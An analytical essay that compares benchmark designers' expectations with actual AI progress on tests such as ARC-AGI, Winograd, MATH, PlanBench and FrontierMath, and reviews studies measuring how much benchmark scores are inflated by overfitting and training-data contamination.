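o3 closely matches part of what Chollet expected, since it proposes programs, tests them and corrects its mistakes while working on a new problem. But he had expected a program search with a language model inside it. In OpenAI's account of o3, the language model directs the process, and it writes and runs programs when they are useful.

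Chollet's own interpretation, on the day of the o3 result, was more favourable to his forecast. In his analysis for ARC Prize, he called the result a "clear confirmation" that guided search over programs was a powerful approach, but admitted he was speculating that o3 searched through chains of thought. It is hard to see how the result could confirm his theory if he was guessing how o3 worked.

He did think that o3 fell short of what he had meant, partly because a computer couldn't run its chains of thought. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, and couldn't learn to reason by itself the way DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned board games.

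That belief did not last long. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without such examples, and it scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 15.8% scored by R1, which had them. ARC Prize reported this in January 2025 and said it no longer expected human labelling to be necessary for beating the test. By June, ARC Prize still counted o3 as a mixture of deep learning and program synthesis, but placed it closer to deep learning.

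The forecast is hard to judge partly because Chollet used "program synthesis" very broadly. In the interview he applied it to Jack Cole's system, which fine-tuned a language model on each puzzle and didn't write programs in the usual sense. If fine-tuning and reasoning in English both count, nearly any system that adapts to a new task would confirm the forecast.

Patel relayed a more specific rival forecast from friends who were optimistic about language models. They expected someone to add reinforcement learning that would encourage a model to continue with "the reasoning traces that end up being correct". Three months later, OpenAI announced o1-preview, which it said had learned through reinforcement learning to refine its chain of thought and correct its own mistakes. Patel's friends did not need grid puzzles to expect this, although Patel also said that a few days earlier they had been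 sure a language model could solve one, and had watched ChatGPT fail.

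## How other tests built on known failures, and dated forecasts, have fared

The ARC-AGI tests offer only a few chances to judge whether their designers had foresight. But researchers have built other tests around what AI failed at in their time, some long before ChatGPT, and we know how most of those tests turned out. Some designers had a theory about what AI lacked, while others mainly expected their test to stay hard for a long time. Since 2021, forecasters have also made dated, numerical predictions about several of these tests, so we can compare the designers with people who had no test to defend.

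### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing AI on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to say what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People hardly notice that they are using what they know about how things fit inside other things. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom had helped Levesque develop the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

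Pairing the sentences blocks some shortcuts. A program that always picks the most recent noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. Since the test uses one of the two at random, the program scores 50% on average. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by noticing which words often occur together. For example, he excluded a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear near each other. The designers thought that without these shortcuts, a program would need common sense to do well.

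No program did much better than chance at a competition in 2016. In 2018, systems built on Google's language model BERT did no better on a version of the test than a program that always gave the most common answer. The best score then rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November. The successful systems were language models trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tuned on similar problems.

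The designers do not believe that these systems had acquired common sense. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the sentences is no surrogate for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the designers, Ernest Davis, in a February 2011 email that he expected "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to solve the sentences without any understanding. The same year, the researcher Ed Hovy remarked that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack the test, and it was a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, who built the first system to do much better than chance.

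The test's critics predicted its fate better than its designers did. Much as on ARC-AGI-1, scores stayed near the floor for years and then rose suddenly, but the designers say the rise didn't mean what they had expected. They had written their rule about words that occur together with only a crude statistical method in mind, and a language model learns much subtler regularities. Today's models have far more common sense than those of 2019, but scores had reached 90% before today's models existed, so the later progress doesn't vindicate the test.

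### The MATH dataset

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics contests. The best model they tested solved 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

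The researchers thought that bigger models would not be enough and that the field would probably need "new algorithmic advancements". They estimated that, if the existing trend continued, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to score 40%. Their GPT-2 results show how the figure can be so large. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of roughly 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases.

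Fifteen months later Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. On the GPT-2 trend, a model of that size would score about 10%, so around 40 points came from something other than size. Google had trained Minerva on a large collection of mathematical text and had it write out its working. Google also sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. Without that step, Minerva scored 33.6%.

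This supports the claim that scale alone was not enough, but none of the additions was a dramatic new algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried one of them, having their models write a solution before giving the answer. Accuracy fell, and they concluded that models could not yet use their own working. The same technique helped Minerva a great deal, probably because a much larger model made fewer mistakes in the intermediate steps.

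That makes it hard to separate the effects of scale from those of mechanism. Extra reasoning was in one sense what models lacked, but it didn't help until they were good enough to benefit from it. The same may be true of ARC-AGI-1, where the jump in scores came from reasoning models built on much better base models than GPT-3. By November 2024 the best models scored over 90% on MATH.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

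The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, the model has to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models have memorized the saying better and are more likely to give its usual ending.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes 11 winning datasets and suggests four causes. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following instructions, imitate undesirable patterns in their training data, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow correct but misleading examples in the prompt. These explanations are more specific than most designers offer, and they gave some reason to expect the problem to grow with scale.

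Several of the trends reversed before McKenzie's paper came out. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell at first as models grew, but rose again once they were large enough. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend on every task either U-shaped or flat. When the models also wrote out intermediate steps, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks rose steadily with model size.

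The explanation about easier tasks may account for some of this. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model can do the easy task but not the real task, so it confidently gives the wrong answer, while a large model can do both. If so, McKenzie was right about the cause, but the trend was still almost no help in predicting how the next generation of models would perform. McKenzie acknowledges the reversals and says they make scaling trends a less reliable guide to larger models.

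Inverse scaling still occurs. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduces tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each of several standard benchmarks. A few problems in any large collection would show this pattern by chance, but it appeared in four families of models, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

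### PlanBench

PlanBench tests whether language models can plan a sequence of actions. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, a classic AI exercise in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Even GPT-4 failed most kinds of Blocksworld test that *PlanBench* (2022) describes. *PlanBench* calls language models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change" and offers the benchmark as a way to measure future progress.

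Scores on PlanBench barely rose for two years. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) described progress as surprisingly slow despite all the models released since GPT-3. It reported that o1 did far better than any of them but was still a long way from saturating the benchmark.

The PlanBench results are evidence against the Foundation's claim that ARC-AGI-1 alone identified the arrival of AI reasoning. Luck could explain o1-preview's small lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ARC-AGI-1, but PlanBench showed a clear difference that same month. Unlike AIME scores, PlanBench scores had not already risen much through ordinary scaling.

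The designers' diagnosis also held up fairly well, because the big improvement came from a new kind of model. But the diagnosis, "Language models cannot plan", was broad and didn't identify what would let them plan. The hope expressed in the 2022 paper for a useful marker of progress can't be scored as a forecast.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025 designers had seen models master many benchmarks, and some had become much more cautious about how long a new one would last. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a set of expert-level academic questions with definite answers. Models did very poorly on it at first, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says it was plausible that they could exceed 50% by the end of that year, because models had often gone from near zero to near perfect in a short time. One of its designers, Dan Hendrycks, was also the lead author of the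 MATH paper, which had estimated that models would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on that test if scaling trends continued.

This estimate was probably a little too optimistic for models without tools. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, gives 46.9% as the top score without tools, for Claude Opus 4.7. That model came out in 2026, so if that figure is right, no model had passed 50% without tools by the end of 2025. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the top score today is likely higher. Models do better with web search and other tools, and the designers did not specify whether their estimate allowed tools.

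The testing firm Artificial Analysis has already moved the exam to a list of legacy tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a test called HLE-Diamond in its main index. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

The designers expected a high score to demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers, but not the ability to do research independently. They did not propose that models lacked a particular mechanism, so there is no such claim to confirm.

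### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, with hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so the chance of guessing one correctly is less than 1%. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems, even when they could write and run code.

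After looking at some of the hardest problems, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that in the near term the only way to solve them without a real specialist would be for someone like a graduate student in a related field to work with AI and algebra software. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark, recalls a feeling at the launch that it would stay difficult for years and that machines would not score above 5%. Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%.

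Epoch then commissioned a harder set called Tier 4, with 50 short research projects written by professors and postdocs. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". In late 2025 GPT-5 Pro held the record at 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%. By May 2026 the AI co-mathematician, a system of agents with no limit on compute, had solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%.

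OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on a corrected version of Tier 4, meaning the model missed one problem. On 12 September 2026, about 14 months after Tier 4's release, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had solved every problem in the set at least once and that Epoch considered it saturated.

At launch, Epoch's second reviewers had found errors in about one problem in 20. An update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. A model could have received no credit for correctly solving a faulty problem, so earlier scores were probably too low, and some of the rise to 98% probably came from fixing the test.

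Models also solved some problems in ways the problems' authors had not intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model appears to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but the author had meant to test a somewhat different one.

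Epoch has since turned to unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and four other systems scored 0%. Because the set of problems is fixed, these scores count failures as well as successes, unlike announcements of individual AI proofs.

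### How the diagnoses turned out

| Test | Weakness it targeted | What its makers or contributors expected | What happened | Verdict on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge (2010–11) | Common sense | Only a system with common sense would do well | Fine-tuned language models reached 90.1% in November 2019 | Wrong, by the designers' own account |
| MATH (2021) | Solving problems in several steps | Larger models alone would not be enough | Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022 and other models passed 90% by late 2024 | Largely right about scale, but the additions were simple |
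| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–23) | Errors that grow with model size | Four causes could make larger models worse | Six of 11 trends turned upward in larger models | Plausible causes, unreliable trends |
| PlanBench (2022) | Planning | Scores would mark progress in planning | o1 brought a big jump in September 2024 without saturating the test | Held up, but was very broad |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Expert academic knowledge and reasoning | 50% was plausible by the end of 2025 | The best score without tools was still below 50% in early 2026 | No mechanism proposed; timing slightly too fast |
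| FrontierMath (2024) and its Tier 4 (2025) | Advanced mathematics | Safe for years, with some Tier 4 problems perhaps lasting decades | 25.2% within six weeks; 98% on Tier 4 by September 2026 | No mechanism proposed; timing far too slow |

Only the first four projects offered much of a theory about why models failed. Two of those theories, for MATH and PlanBench, held up reasonably well, and both amounted to the claim that continuing with the same methods would not work. ARC Prize made that claim too, but added that models needed to adapt while working on a problem. On this small sample, its diagnosis looks better than average.

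These are all well-known tests, and people may remember a test because AI beat it dramatically. A full list would include many obscure tests whose scores rose gradually or that nobody ran again. We therefore can't estimate from this sample how often a plateau ends in a sudden jump. But a jump can follow a plateau when the designers' theory is wrong, as happened with the Winograd sentences.

### Steinhardt's contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

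Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the MATH paper, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind in 2021 to predict scores on four benchmarks. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, so progress they had expected to take nearly four years took less than one. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, they forecast 57.1% for June 2022, and the result was 67.5%.

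Both forecasts were too low. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt writes that the results were far out in the optimistic tail of the forecasters' distributions. Although he had helped design MATH, his own expectations for it had been even lower than theirs. In August 2021, the forecast of 52% for 2025 surprised him, and he doubted that his own range would have reached 50%.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, in the third row, tests understanding of long passages.

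| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were much further off. The low probabilities alone wouldn't show this, because someone who spreads their belief over ten possible ranges can't give a high probability to each. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The experts' real advantage was smaller, because better language models affected all of the questions.

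These forecasters expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions that the Institute could score, individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned things that change slowly or rare events that did not happen, but assuming no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

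### Forecasts for 2025 and beyond

Newer forecasts have been more accurate. Around the start of 2025, the group AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so where the announcement changed the best score, the second column gives the scores before and after it.

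| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very slightly low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | High |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Low |
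| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Very slightly low |

Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their background and expectations may have helped them avoid the caution of forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but Epoch reports that respondents with short timelines did no better than the others. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by 7 points, while assuming no change from o3's score would have given an error of 9 points.

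The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, where it missed by 20 points, though assuming no change would have missed by 47. Based on some respondents' explanations, Epoch suspects that many judged the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The same people were worse at predicting AI's commercial success than its benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. This matters for ARC-AGI too, because the Foundation's claim about coding agents depends partly on how quickly those agents found a market.

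The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with many questions about 2030 or 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. The experts answered in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

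A median like this leaves out a lot of doubt. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel also made near-term forecasts of the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by METR's time horizon. Those forecasts should test the panel better than questions about 2040.

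### Designers, forecasters and trend lines

In the few direct comparisons, designers did not outperform forecasters. On MATH, a designer and the Hypermind forecasters were both too pessimistic, but the forecasters were closer. On FrontierMath, the survey's median of 40% was almost exactly right, while people around the benchmark had expected scores to stay below 5% for years. That comparison is unfair to the benchmark's makers, because most of the forecasters knew about o3. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 people responded after the o3 announcement and 138 before it.

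For Humanity's Last Exam, the designers' rough estimate was about as accurate as a typical forecast from the 2025 survey. They based it on how quickly scores on other benchmarks had risen, as a good outside forecaster would, rather than on a theory of what models lacked.

Trend lines also have a mixed record. The 2022 tournament showed that a trend over time is hard for individuals to beat, but the trend in model size on MATH gave the worst forecast of all. That trend was based on how scores changed when researchers made GPT-2 bigger and changed nothing else. Extrapolation also failed on the inverse scaling tasks, where the trend among small models pointed in the wrong direction for large ones.

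Another simple method is to count every problem that any model has solved at least once. In October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath solved 29% of the problems, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that models had solved 57% at some point. Epoch argued that later models are more likely to solve a problem reliably if a model has already solved it once. The count gives an early indication of where scores are going without any theory of intelligence, but it can be too low. After GPT-5.4's release, models had together solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and the AI co-mathematician soon solved 23 in a single evaluation.

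A designer's theory could be more useful than any of these methods if it explained when a trend would break. The MATH researchers said that the trend in model size would have to break before models did well, and ARC Prize said something similar about ARC-AGI-1. Neither predicted how soon this would happen. In both cases, companies got past the obstacle much sooner than the designers had expected.

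Often there is no forecast to score. Levesque and his colleagues set no date for the Winograd sentences, and neither the Inverse Scaling Prize's aim nor PlanBench's goal of marking progress is a numerical prediction. The contests scored here had no question about ARC-AGI, so we can't compare Chollet's and Knoop's expectations with forecasts of the same scores. The contests' questions were also about how high scores would go, whereas ARC Prize's most successful prediction was about what kind of system would produce them. That prediction can be compared only with informal guesses like the one from Patel's friends.

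## How much of a score gain has been overfitting when someone checked

The contests above judged every forecast against published benchmark scores. If developers inflated those scores by preparing for the tests, the forecasters who expected slower progress were less wrong than they looked. Researchers have tried several times to measure this inflation, usually by giving models a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible and seeing how far the scores fall.

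Some of these studies found almost no overfitting, and others found enough to change which model looked best. The results differ partly because the studies could detect different things.

### Kaggle contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) provides the cleanest measurement, using 120 contests on Kaggle, the platform that now hosts the ARC Prize competition. Kaggle's organisers shuffle the test examples and divide them into public and private parts. Entrants can submit many times and see their score on the public part after each submission. The private part decides who wins, and nobody sees those scores until the contest ends.

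Because the split is random, the two parts should be about equally hard. If entrants consistently score higher on the public part than on the private one, they have probably fitted their programs to the public examples.

Nearly all the contests showed little overfitting. The busiest one had 35,247 submissions, and its private scores closely matched its public scores. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, any effect was typically under one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. Gaps unlikely to arise by chance were more common among the best submissions than among teams' first attempts, so there probably was some overfitting, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples even a tiny effect is detectable.

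Five of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy had larger gaps, and all five had flaws. In one, the split wasn't properly random. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had 90 to 209 examples. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect a test against this kind of overfitting.

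The hidden sets for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have 100 or 120 tasks each, so they are much closer in size to the problem cases than to the healthy ones. If a system can solve half of all the puzzles the designers might write, its scores on two separate sets of 120 would differ by 10 points or more about one time in eight by chance alone. Comparing scores on two hidden ARC-AGI sets could reveal severe overfitting, but it would easily miss overfitting of a few points.

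The Kaggle result is also narrower than it first appears, because the public and private parts of each test came from the same source. Anything that helped with examples of that kind would have raised both scores. Even if every entrant had trained on a million similar examples, the two scores would still have matched.

### New versions of two image tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test whether a program can say what a picture shows. Researchers had tuned their programs on the same published test images for nearly ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both tests (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photos from the original sources and chose them by the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the first set.

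Every program was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet program dropped from 83% to 72%. When allowed five guesses per image, it scored 90% on the new images, roughly level with the winner of a 2013 contest.

Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = tuning to the old test + difference in difficulty + luck

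With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could shift a score by about one point either way, so most of the drop had to come from tuning to the original test or from the new images being harder. Separating these two causes takes scores from a long series of models. Later models came after more years of tuning, so they should have lost the most if tuning were the cause.

The ranking of the models barely changed, and a model that was 10 points ahead of another on the old ImageNet test was typically about 11 points ahead on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the best model scored 98.4% on the old test and an older model scored 88.5%. On the new images they scored 95.5% and 77.5%, so the gap grew from 9.9 points to 18.

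That comparison slightly favors the newer model, because scores near 100% tend to fall by fewer points. The newer model's odds of getting an image right were eight times the older model's on the old test and about six times on the new one. By this measure, the newer model lost some of its advantage, but most of the improvement was clearly real.

The researchers' explanation was that the new images were harder. They had chosen the images by showing online workers a grid of photos and asking which ones belonged to a given category. A picture that nearly everyone picks is usually an obvious example. The researchers then built three correctly labeled versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool.

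| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's agreement rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked each one | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that workers picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice about which correctly labeled images to include moved scores by 14 points. Someone who had built only the easiest version of the test would have reported that models did slightly better on new images.

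Workers had agreed on the original images 71% of the time, slightly less than on the matched version, yet the matched version was much harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a statistical error. The agreement rates were estimates, often from only about ten workers per image. A picture that 60% of all workers would pick still gets at least eight votes out of ten about 17% of the time. The pool of new photos had more borderline pictures than ImageNet did, so a new photo with eight votes was more likely to be a borderline one that got those votes by chance.

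Engstrom and colleagues measured the rates again and corrected for this, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. After the correction, tuning probably inflated scores on ImageNet by no more than about 5 points, and other differences between the two sets of photos may explain some of the remaining drop.

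### Fresh arithmetic problems

Unlike these image programs, which all learned from a fixed set of training pictures, language models learn from whatever text their developers collect, which can easily include the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked how much this mattered for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. In one, Lee owns six shares that cost $40 each and wants to know what price would bring a $24 profit.

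The team tried to make the two sets equally hard by matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% they'd get by guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, language models trained before GSM8K existed, also did about equally well on both sets. A difference in difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain a drop in newer models' scores on the new set.

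The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on them, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Leading models, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also tested some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many of these did substantially worse on the new problems.

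Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops in score, as we would expect if they had been trained on those problems. But this relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. An error of 6 points in a score in the fifties or sixties seriously distorts a comparison between two similar models, but it makes little difference to whether we think Phi-2 can do arithmetic.

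The leading models may have done well because their developers removed the test from the training data more carefully, or because the models were able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

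If they are right, a small drop doesn't show that a model never saw the test. A small drop also becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that can solve nearly every school arithmetic problem will do well on any new set.

### Practice, selection and rankings

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used GSM8K, and found that giving models equal practice removed most of the newer models' apparent advantage. This doesn't contradict the GSM1k result, because the two studies measured different things. A model that has practised on thousands of school arithmetic problems will do better on both GSM8K and GSM1k, because the problems are so alike. Comparing its two scores can show whether it memorised particular questions, but not whether it practised more than its rivals.

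Giving every model the same practice reveals this and makes it easier to compare how well models learn arithmetic. But it doesn't test how an unpractised model would do on the next unfamiliar kind of task, which is what Chollet wanted his puzzles to measure.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by targeting Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. They fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, and adding Arena conversations raised its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment did not measure how much any company had actually gained.

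The test with two identical copies of a model gives a much smaller number. On the Arena's scale, the 17-point gap between the copies means that users would prefer the higher-ranked one about 52.4% of the time. That small advantage was enough to put four other models between them. Choosing the luckiest of several versions can therefore raise a model's rank a lot while making it look only slightly more capable overall.

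People on Kaggle already tracked how much each contest's rankings changed when the private scores came out, and the changes were sometimes dramatic. But when hundreds of entries have almost the same score, luck will reorder them even if nobody has overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues compared scores and ignored ranks.

### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too. Companies had used the benchmark, a set of 500 real software bugs, to advertise their models' coding ability. OpenAI cited two problems that distort scores in opposite directions.

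One was faulty tasks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 82 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Most of these required some detail that the bug description didn't mention, such as a particular name for a new function. Others tested for features that the description didn't include.

A model that fixed every bug in the other 418 tasks but failed these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which left very little room for honest improvement. This limit may also explain the AI Digest survey's only clear overestimate, its forecast of 88%. The respondents may have been roughly right about how good models would become at fixing bugs but wrong about how many of the test's bugs a model could get credit for fixing.

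The other reason was contamination. The bugs come from public projects, and the fixes have been online for years. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material and found that each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, a test required a new option in the web framework Django, "edit_only", that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the option from Django's release notes.

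This kind of memory is especially useful on the faulty tasks, which a capable programmer who had never seen the fix would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean that a model remembered more, and OpenAI concluded that the scores increasingly measured this.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added. It also had a commercial reason to abandon a benchmark on which a rival, Anthropic, held the record. But it named its own model among the contaminated ones, and anyone can check whether a test requires something the description omits.

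These problems matter most for the last few points, where companies were competing. They don't invalidate the much larger rise from GPT-4o to the o3 preview.

### Why the studies disagree

Each of these comparisons changed some things and kept others the same. They can reveal the effect of a developer's preparation only if the change makes that preparation useless, or if the researchers prepare every model in the same way.

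| Study | What stayed the same | What the comparison could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roelofs and colleagues | Everything except the particular examples | Tuning to the public examples | Practice on similar examples |
| Recht and colleagues | The source of the photos and the instructions for choosing them | Tuning that grew over the years | An equal boost to every model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The style and difficulty of the problems | Memorised problems | Practice on that style of problem |
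| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | The questions, with equal practice for every model | Unequal practice | How models would do on unfamiliar tasks |
| Singh and colleagues (identical copies) | The model itself | The effect of luck on a published rank | Practice on Arena conversations, which they tested separately |

When a new test is very similar to the old one, it is easier to say what caused a drop in scores, because less has changed. But more kinds of preparation for the old test also still help on the new one, which is probably the main reason the most reassuring results come from the closest comparisons.

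The developers in these studies also targeted tests in very different ways. Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why years of tuning led to so little overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One is that researchers mostly kept changes that brought a clear improvement, so they learned less about the test than their number of attempts suggests. The other is that they trained similar kinds of programs on the same fixed set of images, and few programs produced that way would do well on the test images without also doing well on others.

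Neither explanation is very reassuring about today's language models. Their developers choose the training data, can generate as much of it as they can afford, and can train a model to reproduce successful reasoning. The 2019 results are good evidence that checking a score many times does less harm than people feared, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when a company builds a training set around a test.

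The answer also depends on whether we care about a model's score or its rank. ImageNet scores predicted accuracy on new photos poorly but still showed which program was better, whereas on Chatbot Arena luck alone could change a model's rank.

### How much overfitting is there on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2?

The ARC Prize Foundation believes overfitting has helped models on both grid tests, but Chollet and colleagues could not measure by how much, and nobody else has measured it.

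Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of the colour code is good evidence that it was exposed to ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how many points that exposure added. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that exposure can add little, since some models may well have seen GSM8K and still did just as well on new problems.

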